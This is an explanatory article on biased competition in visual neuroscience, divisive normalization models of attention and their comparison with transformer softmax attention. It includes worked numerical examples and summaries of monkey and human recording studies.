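# Biased competition, divisive normalization and softmax attention

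## What is being compared?

Biased competition, divisive normalization and softmax attention all concern how some inputs to a system come to count for more than others. Biased competition is a theory from neuroscience that stimuli compete for representation in the brain and that attention biases the competition toward the relevant ones. Divisive normalization is a computation by which neurons limit one another's responses, and neuroscientists use it to model that competition. Softmax attention, from machine learning, sets how much each part of a text contributes to the processing of every other part. It is the central operation of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models.

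Neural and artificial attention share a name and an arithmetic operation. Both divide each competitor's strength by a total over the competitors. In *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, Yang and Wang (2020) granted that the two look rather different but argued that they are "very closely related". Judging that claim requires knowing some terms from both fields.

### Crowded receptive fields

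A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. The receptive field of a visual neuron is the region of the visual field in which a stimulus can change that rate. A neuron also fires more to some stimuli, called its preferred stimuli, than to others. For example, it may fire strongly to a vertical bar inside its receptive field and hardly at all to a horizontal bar in the same place.

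Gain is the factor that relates a neuron's input to its response. If attention raises the gain by 20 percent, a stimulus that used to evoke 50 spikes per second now evokes 60, and one that used to evoke 10 now evokes 12. The neuron prefers the same stimulus as before and simply responds more to everything. That is a change in response gain. Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, distinguish it from a change in contrast gain, where the neuron responds as though the stimulus itself had become higher in contrast. (The difference matters for strong stimuli. A neuron already near its maximum has little to gain from more contrast.)

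Receptive fields grow along the ventral stream, the chain of cortical areas that supports object recognition. The stream runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, which is divided into TEO and TE. In *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*, Desimone and Duncan (1995) gave typical sizes near the centre of gaze: about 0.2 degrees in V1, 3 in V4, 6 in TEO and 25 in TE. For comparison, a thumb at arm's length covers roughly 2 degrees and a dinner plate roughly 25. Large fields are useful because they let a neuron respond to a cup wherever the cup's image falls on the retina.

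Summing inputs over a whole receptive field can make a neuron's response ambiguous. Desimone and Duncan imagined a colour-sensitive neuron that sums wavelengths in this way. From its response alone, one might not know whether the field contained one red object, two yellow ones or three green ones.

When several stimuli fall in a real neuron's receptive field, its response is typically close to the average of its responses to each alone, rather than their sum (Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean, 2023, *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*). Averaging still leaves the response ambiguous. Suppose a neuron fires 60 spikes per second to stimulus A and 10 to stimulus B. Shown both, it fires at about 35, but a single, moderately effective stimulus C might also produce 35. The pair and C would then be indistinguishable from this neuron's rate alone.

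Reading several neurons together can still leave it unclear which features belong to the same object. Reynolds and Desimone (1999), in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*, described two hypothetical cells with large receptive fields, one that responds to vertical bars of any colour and one that responds to dark bars of any orientation. When two different bars are in the field, both cells become somewhat active. An observer can tell from their activity that something vertical and something dark are present, but not whether these are the same bar. People make the corresponding mistake when their attention is divided, and viewers of a briefly flashed red B and green C often report a green B and a red C. On Reynolds and Desimone's account, when attention goes to one bar, both cells respond as though that bar were alone, so an observer can safely assign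 the two features to one object.

The loss of information is only partial. Desimone and Duncan pointed out that neighbouring neurons have partly overlapping receptive fields, so a population of them retains some information about where things are, and the visual system can handle more than one object in parallel to some extent. But each added object leaves less information about the others. Desimone and Duncan therefore treated the receptive field as a resource for which objects must compete, and built the theory of biased competition on that idea.

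Divisive normalization gives the competition an arithmetic form by dividing each neuron's drive (what its response would be without suppression or attention) by a constant plus the summed drive of a pool of neurons:

$$R_i = \frac{D_i}{\sigma + \sum_j D_j}$$

Here $R_i$ is the response of neuron $i$, $D_i$ is its drive, and $\sigma$ is the constant.

### Softmax attention, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 512 numbers in the basic version. Attention is the step that updates the vector at one position with information from other positions.

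The network multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices learned in training to produce a query, a key and a value. Yang and Wang explain these names by comparison with a dictionary. A reader looks up a word (the query), finds the identical headword (the key), and reads its explanation (the value). In a transformer, by contrast, every key matches the query to some degree, and the result is a blend of all the values, weighted by how closely their keys match the query.

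The degree of match is a dot product: multiply the query and the key entry by entry and add up the results. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in the query, gives a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into weights. It raises the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them. Finally, the network multiplies each value by its weight and adds the products. For a query $q$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$:

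$$z_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

The square root affects how sharp the competition is. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the entries of query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With the 64 entries they used, unscaled scores would typically differ from zero by about 8. They suspected that scores this large push softmax into a region where its gradients, which drive learning, are very small.

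A small example with invented numbers shows the whole operation for the query at "slept" in the input "the cat slept". Each query has four entries and each value has two. The query at "slept" is (2, 1, 0, 1). Each logit is the dot product divided by the square root of 4, so it is half the dot product.

| Item | Key | Dot product | Logit | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
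| the | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (10, 0) |
| cat | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
| slept | (1, 0, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (10, 10) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights, which sum to 1. The output is 0.09 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (10, 10), or about (3.3, 9.1). It is closest to the value of "cat", but the other two values also contribute. Without the square root, the logits would be 0, 4 and 2, and the weight on "cat" would be 0.87.

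If only the key of "slept" changes, so that its logit rises from 1 to 2, the weights become 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. The weight on "cat" drops from 0.67 to 0.47, although its key, logit and value haven't changed. Because the weights must sum to 1, one item can gain weight only if others lose it, and in this sense the items compete.

Sometimes certain items must be excluded from the competition. When a transformer generates text, a position must not draw on later words, so Vaswani and colleagues set the logits of later positions to minus infinity. This makes their exponentials zero and removes them from the sum. In the example, only "the" and "cat" would then compete for a query at "cat".

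A single query produces one weighted average, which blurs together information from different positions. To process a verb, for example, the model may need information about its subject from one position and its tense from another. The transformer therefore runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The original model used eight heads with 64-entry queries, keys and values, and combined their outputs with another learned matrix. Because each head has its own softmax, an item that gets almost no weight in one head can get most of the weight in another.

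A layer consists of such a set of heads followed by a small network that processes each position separately. Each of these steps adds its result to the vector already at that position, so the earlier content persists alongside what attention has brought in. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six layers to read the source sentence and six more to write the translation, and each layer computes new queries, keys and values from the output of the layer below. (Transformers also contain an operation called layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Yang and Wang compare that with neural normalization too, but it is a separate operation from softmax attention.)

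### The global workspace

Global workspace theory is a theory of conscious access, which is what happens when a piece of information becomes available for report, reasoning and deliberate action. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988. He started from the idea that the brain contains many specialized processors, for vision, language, movement and so on, which work in parallel and largely independently. The workspace connects them. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe conscious processing as temporarily selecting one piece of information and broadcasting it to all the processors that can receive it.

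Broadcast means that the same content becomes available to many processes at once. A person who consciously sees a cup can name it, reach for it, remember it a minute later or wonder whose it is. Dehaene and Naccache treat being able to report something as a key sign that it has entered the workspace, because speech processors are among those that receive the broadcast.

Representations compete to enter the workspace because its capacity is limited. On their account, the workspace can attend to only one representation at a time, which is why people absorbed in one task can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene, and why handling one stimulus can delay the perception of the next by hundreds of milliseconds. Desimone and Duncan also describe a limited capacity, but their limit is largely at the input, where several objects fall within the same receptive fields.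 They cite experiments in which two objects interfere with each other when flashed together but not when they appear about a second apart, even though the viewer must still remember both and report on them at the end. The bottleneck in perceiving objects could well be different from the bottleneck in sharing contents.

Ignition marks a stimulus's entry into awareness. Dehaene and Naccache write that when a stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness, brain activity changes late and suddenly, about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus. The activity amplifies itself and becomes a sustained state that spreads across the prefrontal cortex and many connected circuits. A stimulus below threshold evokes only a local wave of activity that soon fades. When the same stimulus is presented many times exactly at threshold, the responses can fall into two separate groups, as if each trial either triggered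 ignition or did not.

Gain control in a sensory area does much less. It adjusts a signal's strength according to its context but does not send the signal to other areas, though they may go on to use it. *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* describes normalization as an automatic gain control that lets neurons work over a broad range of inputs. The adjustment is also smooth. In the formula above, with $\sigma$ set to 10 and a neuron alone in its pool, drives of 10, 20 and 40 give responses of 0.50, 0.67 and 0.80. There is no threshold at which the response jumps and then sustains itself.

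### Two questions

One question is how closely the neural and artificial computations agree mathematically. For attention to a location, Yang and Wang match the key to a neuron's preferred location, the query to the location the animal attends to, and the value to the neuron's response before attention acts on it. The denominators also look alike. But softmax exponentiates its scores and has no constant $\sigma$. It also sums the weighted values, whereas in Yang and Wang's neural case each neuron keeps its own adjusted response. A change of variables may remove some of these differences, but perhaps not all of them.

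The other question is what the agreement, however close, implies about workspace-like processing. Both workspace theory and models of early vision include competition, so finding it in a transformer does not by itself favour either comparison. Neural normalization occurs as early as the retina, far from anything Baars or Dehaene would count as a workspace, which suggests reading softmax attention as a form of gain control. But attention also moves content between positions. In the example, part of the value of "cat" ended up at the position of "slept", whereas gain control only rescales a signal in place. The shared use of division does not settle whether this movement amounts to broadcast, or whether anything in a transformer corresponds to limited capacity or ignition.

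## What did Desimone and Duncan propose, and what did recordings show?

Desimone and Duncan began from two facts about how people see cluttered displays. In the kind of experiment they described, black and white letters flash up too briefly for an eye movement, and the viewer reports only the black ones. Viewers are much less likely to report a given black letter when there are two others than when it is the only one, which shows that their capacity is limited. Adding white letters, however, can leave accuracy almost unchanged, because viewers can filter out unwanted information, an ability called selectivity.

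The theory explains both facts as biased competition. The black letters compete strongly with one another because they are all relevant, which gives them an advantage. The white letters lack this advantage, so they interfere little. Other experiments suggested that the competitors are whole objects. People can identify two properties of one object, such as orientation and contrast, about as easily as one property, but they do worse when the two properties belong to different objects, even if the objects overlap.

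In the ventral stream, objects compete for receptive fields, so attention should affect a neuron most when relevant and irrelevant objects fall inside the same field. Some recordings that bear on this prediction predate the 1995 paper and helped shape it, so they are weaker tests than later experiments.

### Where the bias comes from

Some of the bias is bottom-up, meaning it comes from the stimuli themselves. Large, bright, fast-moving or suddenly appearing objects have an advantage, and so does an object that differs from its surroundings. Desimone and Duncan linked this last advantage to suppression in visual cortex, where a cell's response to an otherwise ideal stimulus can disappear if similar stimuli fill the region around its receptive field. An object unlike its neighbors escapes this suppression. Novel stimuli also have an advantage. An inverted letter among upright ones is easier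 to find than an upright letter among inverted ones, and in part of the inferior temporal cortex, up to a third of cells respond less to a picture as the monkey becomes familiar with it.

Finding a particular object, such as a set of keys, also requires top-down bias, which favours whatever is relevant to the current task. Desimone and Duncan proposed that this bias depends on an attentional template, a short-term description of the information needed, held in working memory (which keeps information active for a few seconds while a task requires it). The template can specify a colour, a shape, a location or a combination of these, and inputs that match it gain an advantage. On this view, attending to a location is one case of a more general process.

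The template also explains why some searches are hard. A large white vertical bar is harder to find among objects that share two of those three properties than among objects that share only one. The more closely a distractor matches the template, the more it receives of the bias meant for the target, and the smaller the target's advantage.

In *Visual attention mediated by biased competition in extrastriate visual cortex*, Desimone (1998) named the prefrontal cortex as a main source of the top-down signal, but called this perhaps the most speculative part of the theory. Prefrontal cells keep firing while a monkey remembers a cue, and intervening stimuli do not disrupt this activity as they do in the inferior temporal cortex. Cooling a small part of the prefrontal cortex made memory-related activity in the inferior temporal cortex less selective. These findings fit the proposal, but the definitive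 experiments on prefrontal feedback had not yet been done.

### Competition without a spotlight

Neuroscientists then commonly described attention as a spotlight that enhances the processing of one location at a time. On this view, a person looking for a face in a crowd moves the spotlight from face to face. In difficult searches, each added distractor typically delays the response by about 50 milliseconds, and supporters of this view interpreted the delay as the time spent on each item.

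Desimone and Duncan instead called attention "an emergent property" of a slow competition in which all the objects in view take part at once. They meant that no separate device does the selecting. Many mechanisms raise or lower each object's competitive strength, and "attention" is a name for the outcome. A difficult search takes longer with more distractors because the competition takes longer to settle.

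One way to compare the two views is to measure how long one object interferes with the next. If a spotlight spends about 50 milliseconds on each item, two letters shown in succession should stop interfering once the gap exceeds a few dozen milliseconds. Duncan and two colleagues found that the interference lasted several hundred milliseconds. This result counts against a fast spotlight, but hybrid models with both serial and parallel stages are harder to rule out.

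Brain damage provides another kind of evidence. Damage on one side can cause neglect, in which a patient disregards the opposite side of space and may shave only half the face. Neglect can follow damage to the parietal cortex, the frontal cortex, the thalamus or several other structures. The deficit often depends on competition. A patient who can see a single object on the affected side stops seeing it when a second object appears on the good side. In monkeys, damage to the posterior parietal cortex of one hemisphere biases eye movements toward the damaged side, and further damage to the matching area in the other hemisphere corrects the bias. This makes more sense if the first lesion upset a balance and the second restored it. If the first had simply destroyed part of a spotlight's controls, the second should have made the deficit worse.

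### Two stimuli in one receptive field

Moran and Desimone (1985), in *Selective attention gates visual processing in the extrastriate cortex*, trained monkeys to perform a discrimination task on a stimulus at one location and ignore a stimulus at another. Instruction trials at the start of each run showed the monkey which location mattered. For each neuron, the experimenters chose an effective stimulus, which evoked a strong response, and an ineffective one, which did not. Since only the effective stimulus drove the cell, they could compare the cell's responses when the monkey attended to that stimulus and when it ignored it.

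When both stimuli lay inside the receptive field of a cell in V4 or the inferior temporal cortex, the attended one largely determined the response. With the same display on the screen, the cell fired strongly if the monkey attended to the effective stimulus and much less if it attended to the ineffective one, as if the receptive field had shrunk around the target. The effect was measured with an attenuation index, which Sereno (1990) describes as the response when the monkey ignored the effective stimulus divided by the response when the monkey attended to it. A value of 1 means no effect, and lower values mean stronger filtering.

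Sereno also describes an ambiguity that Moran and Desimone had noted. In their first design, the stimuli at the two locations always differed in some feature such as colour, so the monkeys might have selected by colour instead of by location. This ambiguity matters more for the idea that a receptive field shrinks around a location than for biased competition, in which either kind of selection can supply the bias.

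Attention had no effect on a V4 cell's response when one stimulus was inside the cell's receptive field and the other was outside. Desimone and Duncan took this as support for their theory, because the two stimuli were no longer competing for that cell. In V1, where receptive fields were too small to hold both stimuli, attention also had no effect when one was inside and the other outside.

Later studies showed that attention can affect the response to a single stimulus, though usually not by much. Desimone's review mentions an increase of about 20 percent in V4 that appeared only when the task was difficult, and several studies that found no increase. Stimulus contrast may account for some of the disagreement. In *Attentional Modulation of Visual Processing*, Reynolds and Chelazzi (2004) show a V4 neuron that responded to a pattern at 10 percent contrast only when the monkey attended to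 it. Its firing then peaked at about 35 spikes per second. At 80 percent contrast, the neuron was already responding to the pattern as strongly as it could, and attention made no measurable difference. An experiment with a single high-contrast stimulus could easily miss this effect.

Attention can change a cell's activity before any stimulus appears. *Mechanisms of Visual Attention in the Human Cortex* (Kastner and Ungerleider, 2000) reports that neurons in V2 and V4 fired 30 to 40 percent faster when monkeys attended to a location inside the receptive field that was still empty. Desimone interpreted this increase as the top-down bias itself, observable before any competition begins.

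The results in Motter (1993), *Focal attention produces spatially selective processing in visual cortical areas*, conflicted more seriously with the theory. Motter recorded from 672 neurons in V1, V2 and V4 while monkeys reported the orientation of one cued stimulus in a ring of three to eight. Only one stimulus lay in the receptive field, so on a simple reading of the theory, attention should have had little effect. But it changed responses in all three areas, including V1. Desimone and Duncan were most surprised that cueing the target's location suppressed responses to the target almost as often as it increased them.

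Desimone and Duncan pointed out that Motter found these effects only with many distractors, whereas Moran and Desimone had used just one. More objects could create more competition for the bias to resolve. Motter's cue also appeared on the screen with the target, which might have had sensory effects of its own. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they came after the result. They also make the prediction less specific, since competition now extends beyond the receptive field whenever there are enough objects. The suggestion about crowding could be tested by measuring whether the outside stimuli change a neuron's response while the monkey attends elsewhere. By 1999 nobody had done this for Motter's displays.

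Other recordings supported the original pattern, with much larger attentional effects in V4 when the target and distractor shared a receptive field than in any other arrangement. Treue and Maunsell found the same in MT and MST, dorsal-stream areas that respond to motion. Another group, using a different task and different stimuli, did not find strong effects in MT, so the effect may depend on the task.

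### Selecting a target from memory

In Moran and Desimone's task, the monkey knew the target's location. Chelazzi and colleagues (1993), in *A neural basis for visual search in inferior temporal cortex*, tested whether a remembered object could bias the competition when the monkey did not know where it would appear. A monkey saw a picture at the centre of its gaze and held it in memory during a blank delay. Two to five pictures then appeared away from the centre, and the monkey had to move its eyes to the one that matched. The experimenters again chose one picture that made the recorded cell respond strongly (the good stimulus) and others that did not (the poor stimuli).

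Desimone and Duncan describe the average response of 22 cells. During the delay, cells fired more if their good stimulus was the one the monkey had to remember, which could reflect the template. When the pictures appeared, the cells at first responded to their good stimulus whether or not it was the target. Within 200 milliseconds, firing fell if the good stimulus was a distractor, even though it was still inside the receptive field, but stayed high if it was the target. This change occurred about 100 milliseconds before the eyes moved, early enough in principle to guide the movement.

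A larger study of 88 neurons by the same group showed more directly that the stimuli competed. On trials without a target, when neither picture matched the template, adding the poor stimulus still suppressed the response to the good one. When the good stimulus was the target, this suppression disappeared by the time of the eye movement, and the cell fired about as much as it did for the good stimulus alone. When the poor stimulus was the target, firing dropped almost to the level for the poor stimulus alone. Reynolds and Chelazzi report a similar pattern in 76 V4 neurons, where the responses separated 150 to 160 milliseconds after the display appeared.

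The early response to targets and distractors alike looks like parallel competition. Desimone and Duncan conceded that it could also come from a spotlight of attention that switches between pictures too fast for the recordings to detect. They preferred their own account because memory mechanisms already known in the inferior temporal cortex could explain the result without such a spotlight. This argument from simplicity doesn't rule out the serial alternative.

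### Competition in the human brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygenation, an indirect sign of neural activity. It cannot normally isolate single neurons, so Kastner and colleagues looked for competition in the total response of each visual area. Kastner and Ungerleider describe how the team showed four colourful pictures at nearby locations, either one after another or all at once. The total stimulation over time was the same in both conditions, but the pictures could suppress the responses to one another only when they appeared together. Meanwhile, participants counted letters at the centre of the screen, which kept their attention away from the pictures.

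The signal in V1 was similar in both conditions. In V2 it was weaker when the pictures appeared together, and the reduction was especially large in V4 and TEO. This pattern would be expected if the pictures compete within receptive fields, which are larger in the later areas. Spacing the pictures 4 degrees apart abolished the suppression in V2 and reduced it in V4 but did not affect it in TEO. At 6 degrees, the suppression weakened further in V4 and was still unchanged in TEO.

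When participants attended to the picture location nearest the centre, activity rose in both conditions, but it rose more when the pictures appeared together. Attention therefore cancelled some of the suppression, most strongly in V4 and TEO. In another experiment, participants attended to the location for 11 seconds before any picture appeared. Activity rose during this wait, even in V1, where attention had not changed the response to the pictures.

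These results extend the monkey findings to people and show that competition depends on spacing. However, an fMRI signal pools many neurons, some that prefer the attended picture and some that do not. It cannot show whether each neuron's response moves toward its response to the attended picture alone, as the theory requires.

### Measuring each stimulus's influence

Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone (1999) tested this with recordings in *Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4*. They ran two experiments, one on competition without attention and one on how attention changes it.

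The first experiment used 18 V4 neurons from one monkey, which simply looked at a central spot. The stimuli were bars in four orientations and four colours, 16 in all. One bar, the reference, stayed the same throughout a session and always appeared at one position in the receptive field. Any of the 16 could appear as the probe at a second position. The neuron's responses to the reference alone, each probe alone and each pair gave two indices, after division by the neuron's highest firing rate:

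$$\text{selectivity} = \text{probe} - \text{reference}, \qquad \text{sensory interaction} = \text{pair} - \text{reference}$$

Selectivity is positive if the neuron prefers the probe. Sensory interaction is positive if adding the probe raises the response and negative if it lowers it. Reynolds and colleagues plotted one index against the other for all 16 probes and fitted a straight line with slope $w$. Rearranging the equation of the line gives

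$$\text{pair} = w \cdot \text{probe} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{reference} + \text{offset}$$

The slope is therefore the probe's weight in an average. At 0 the probe has no influence, at 1 it alone determines the response, and at 0.5 the two stimuli have equal weight.

One neuron fired 11.75 spikes per second to its reference. Adding a probe that evoked 4.51 on its own lowered the response to 5.31, and adding one that evoked 17.80 raised it to 13.81. The neuron's slope was 0.67. Of the 18 neurons, 16 had slopes between 0 and 1, and the other two had slopes indistinguishable from 0. The probe changed the response significantly in 83 pairs, and in 71 of these (86 percent) the change was toward the response to the probe alone. Most of the exceptions were probes that raised the response even though they evoked a weaker response alone than the reference did, so averaging describes the responses well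 but not exactly.

The same neuron responded more strongly to its reference than to 13 of the 16 probes, yet the reference had a weight of only 0.33. A stimulus that evokes little firing can still strongly influence the response to a pair. Reynolds and colleagues concluded that a stimulus's influence and the response it evokes are separate variables.

The second experiment added attention. Three monkeys watched for a diamond shape at a cued location while sequences of bars appeared at four locations, two inside the neuron's receptive field and two on the other side of the screen. The monkey might attend to the far side, to the probe or to the reference. The analysis covered 67 neurons in V2 and 57 in V4, with 346 pairs of stimuli between them. Because there was time to test only a few pairs on each neuron, the lines were fitted across neurons. The slopes were:

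| Area | Attention away | Attention on probe | Attention on reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 (208 pairs) | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| V4 (138 pairs) | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

When attention was directed away from both stimuli, they had about equal influence on the neuron's response. Attending to either one moved the response toward what that stimulus evoked alone, whether this meant more firing or less. A spotlight model in which attention only enhances responses would not explain the decreases.

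The effects look stronger among the pairs for which attention changed the response significantly, a little under half in each area. In V4, attending to the probe raised the slope for these pairs from 0.49 to 0.83, and attending to the reference lowered it from 0.60 to 0.21. In V2, the slope rose from 0.47 to 0.69 and fell from 0.55 to 0.24. Choosing pairs because they show an effect tends to exaggerate its size, so the table is the better guide to the typical neuron. Attention was also far from a complete filter, since for roughly a quarter of all pairs the probe changed the response significantly but attending to the reference had no significant effect.

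### The 1999 model

Reynolds and colleagues then showed that a small circuit could produce these results. Two groups of input neurons, one driven by the reference and one by the probe, both connect to the neuron being recorded. Each group excites it directly and inhibits it through intermediate cells. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the activities of the two groups, the total excitation $E$ and inhibition $I$ are

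$$E = w_1^+ x_1 + w_2^+ x_2, \qquad I = w_1^- x_1 + w_2^- x_2$$

where $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the strengths of the excitatory and inhibitory connections. The neuron's firing rate $y$ changes over time according to an equation that Stephen Grossberg had introduced in 1973:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = (B - y)E - yI - Ay$$

$B$ is the neuron's maximum firing rate. The first term pushes the rate up, but by less and less as $y$ approaches $B$. The second term pulls the rate down in proportion to both the inhibition and the current rate. In the third, $A$ is the rate at which activity decays without any input. The neuron settles when these effects balance and $dy/dt$ is zero. Collecting the terms in $y$ then gives $BE = y(E + I + A)$, so the equilibrium is

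$$y = \frac{BE}{E + I + A}$$

This is a form of divisive normalization, with $A$ as the constant in the denominator and the excitation and inhibition from both stimuli as the normalization pool. The connection strengths are drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each simulated neuron. Attention multiplies both the excitatory and the inhibitory connections from the attended stimulus by 5. The model's three parameters are this factor, $B$ (set to 1) and $A$ (set to 0.2).

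Suppose the reference has an excitatory strength of 0.8 and an inhibitory strength of 0.2, the probe has the reverse, and both inputs have an activity of 1. The reference alone gives 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, and the probe alone gives 0.17. Together they give 1/2.2, or 0.45, which is between the two. Attending to the reference raises $E$ to 4.2 and $I$ to 1.8, and the response to the pair becomes 0.68. Attending to the probe swaps those totals and gives 0.29. If the reference is alone, attention raises the response only from 0.67 to 0.77, because no second stimulus competes with it. In the model, the same mechanism therefore produces both the weak effect of attention with one stimulus and the strong effect with two.

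The model also explains how a stimulus can have more influence than its own response suggests. A stimulus with strong excitation and equally strong inhibition evokes only a moderate response, but it adds a lot to the denominator and so strongly influences the response to a pair. Because influence and response are separate, one can rewrite the model as a sum of weights times values, which is nearly the form of softmax attention.

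In simulations of 100 neurons, the slope was 0.52 without attention, 0.78 with attention on the probe and 0.18 with attention on the reference. Reynolds and colleagues compared these shifts with those in the recorded pairs that attention had changed significantly, and they match closely. The simulated shifts are larger than those across all the recorded pairs, especially with attention on the reference, where the recorded slope fell only to 0.34. A multiplier smaller than 5 would reduce the gap.

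We can infer little about the actual wiring from this fit. Reynolds and colleagues presented the model to show that biased competition could account for the data, and noted that circuits with lateral inhibition or synchronized firing might do so too. The model also predicts that raising the contrast of one stimulus in a pair should pull the response to the pair toward the response to that stimulus alone, and that attending to the fainter stimulus should counteract this. Kastner and Ungerleider describe V4 recordings that fit both predictions. When the monkey attended elsewhere, the higher-contrast stimulus tended to dominate, and attending to the lower-contrast stimulus reduced the neuron's response.

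## How does the Reynolds–Heeger normalization model work?

The 1999 circuit model described one neuron and two stimuli. Reynolds and Heeger extended it to a population of neurons, and to attention of any width, by building on David Heeger's 1992 model of V1, which did not include attention. The 1992 model explained two ways in which V1 neurons depart from simple addition.

### Two puzzles in primary visual cortex

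A V1 neuron's response levels off, or saturates, at high contrast (the difference between the light and dark parts of a pattern). The simplest model of the neuron doesn't include this saturation. In that model, the neuron adds up the light in its receptive field, with positive weights in some places and negative weights in others, and fires in proportion to the total, so its response doubles whenever contrast doubles.

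The neuron's response saturates even when the stimulus suits the neuron poorly and evokes only weak firing. Saturation must therefore depend on the contrast of the stimulus rather than on a limit to how fast the neuron can fire.

The other puzzle is that stimuli that cannot drive a neuron can still suppress its response. For example, a neuron may respond best to vertical stripes and not at all to horizontal ones, yet its response to vertical stripes falls when horizontal stripes are laid over them. Patterns outside the neuron's receptive field can also lower its response.

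Dividing each neuron's drive by the pooled drive of many neurons, with many different preferences, solves both puzzles. For a single pattern of contrast $c$, the response becomes

$$r(c) = \frac{\alpha c}{c + \sigma}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest response that the pattern can evoke, which depends on how well the pattern matches the neuron's tuning. The semi-saturation constant $\sigma$ is the contrast at which the response reaches half of $\alpha$.

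Suppose a hypothetical neuron has $\sigma$ = 20 percent, with $\alpha$ equal to 60 spikes per second for vertical stripes and 12 for tilted ones. At 20 percent contrast, it fires 30 spikes per second in response to vertical stripes and 6 in response to tilted ones. At 100 percent contrast, the rates are 50 and 10. Both responses level off because any high-contrast pattern excites many neurons in the pool, which enlarges the denominator. The ratio between them stays at 5 to 1, so the neuron's preference doesn't change with contrast. If horizontal stripes at 40 percent contrast are added to vertical ones at 20 percent, they add 40 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. The response then drops from 30 to 60 × 20/80, or 15 spikes per second.

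### The 2009 model, step by step

Reynolds and Heeger's model is a grid of simulated neurons, each with a preferred position and a preferred feature, such as an orientation or a direction of motion. The computation has five steps.

1. Each neuron receives a stimulus drive $D$, which depends on how well the stimulus matches its preferred position and feature.
2. The attention field $A$ multiplies the drive. It equals 1 for most neurons and is higher for those that prefer the attended position or feature. In the simulations, it peaked at 2 or 5.
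3. Averaging the multiplied drives over a broad neighbourhood of positions and features gives the suppressive drive $S$. In the simulations, this neighbourhood was four times as wide in space as the region that could excite the neuron.
4. The multiplied drive is divided by the suppressive drive plus $\sigma$.
5. The neuron fires in proportion to the amount by which the result exceeds a threshold $T$, and stays silent below it.

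For neuron $i$, with weights $s_{ij}$ that add up to 1 across the neighbourhood, the steps combine into

$$R_i \propto \max\left(0,\; \frac{A_i D_i}{S_i + \sigma} - T\right), \qquad S_i = \sum_j s_{ij} A_j D_j$$

The attention field appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Because attention acts before the division, it can lower a neuron's response even though no gain in the attention field is below 1. An earlier model by Geoffrey Boynton applied attention after normalization and could produce such decreases only with gains below 1.

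The model produces biased competition, with the attention field as the bias. As in the 1999 circuit, attending to the less effective of two stimuli lowers a neuron's response to the pair, because attention to that stimulus mainly increases the denominator.

The attention field can have any shape. A field that is narrow in space and flat across features represents attention to a place. One that is narrow in features and flat across space represents attention to a feature, such as upward motion, wherever it appears. A field with several peaks in space represents attention to several places at once.

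Reynolds and Heeger used the flexible shape of the attention field to explain conflicting findings about tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against a feature such as orientation. McAdams and Maunsell found in 1999 that attention scales the curves of V4 neurons without changing their width, whereas an earlier study of V4 found that attention also narrows them. In the model, an attention field that is flat across features scales the curve. A field that peaks at one feature gives extra drive only to neurons that prefer similar features, which narrows the curve.

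The Reynolds–Heeger model doesn't specify the neural circuits that would carry out its computations. It also describes only steady responses, so it doesn't explain why attention sometimes has no effect on the first burst of firing after a high-contrast stimulus appears, or why attention makes firing less variable from trial to trial.

### Contrast gain and response gain

Depending on the sizes of the stimulus and the attention field, the model produces either of the two effects that neuroscientists had treated as rivals. Suppose first that the stimulus is small and the attention field is wide. Attention then multiplies the drive of the recorded neuron and of everything active in its pool by the same factor $g$:

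$$r(c) = \frac{\alpha g c}{g c + \sigma} = \frac{\alpha c}{c + \sigma/g}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $g$ gives the second form, which is the original equation with a smaller semi-saturation constant. The neuron responds as though the contrast were $g$ times higher, but its maximum is still $\alpha$, so this is a pure change in contrast gain.

Now suppose that the stimulus is large and the attention field is narrow. The part of the stimulus around the receptive field still adds to the suppression, but attention does not multiply it. If $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of this surrounding suppression, then

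$$r(c) = \frac{\alpha g c}{g c + \beta c + \sigma}$$

At very high contrast, $\sigma$ becomes negligible and the response approaches $\alpha g/(g + \beta)$. Attention therefore raises the maximum response, which is characteristic of a change in response gain.

The table gives responses in spikes per second for $\alpha$ = 60, $\sigma$ = 20 percent, $g$ = 2 and $\beta$ = 0.9. Without attention, $g$ is 1.

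| Contrast | Small stimulus, wide field: ignored | attended | Increase | Large stimulus, narrow field: ignored | attended | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.0 | 20.0 | 67% | 10.2 | 17.4 | 71% |
| 20% | 30.0 | 40.0 | 33% | 20.7 | 30.8 | 49% |
| 50% | 42.9 | 50.0 | 17% | 26.1 | 36.4 | 39% |
| 100% | 50.0 | 54.5 | 9% | 28.6 | 38.7 | 35% |

With the small stimulus, attention has almost no effect at full contrast. With the large one, it still adds about 10 spikes per second.

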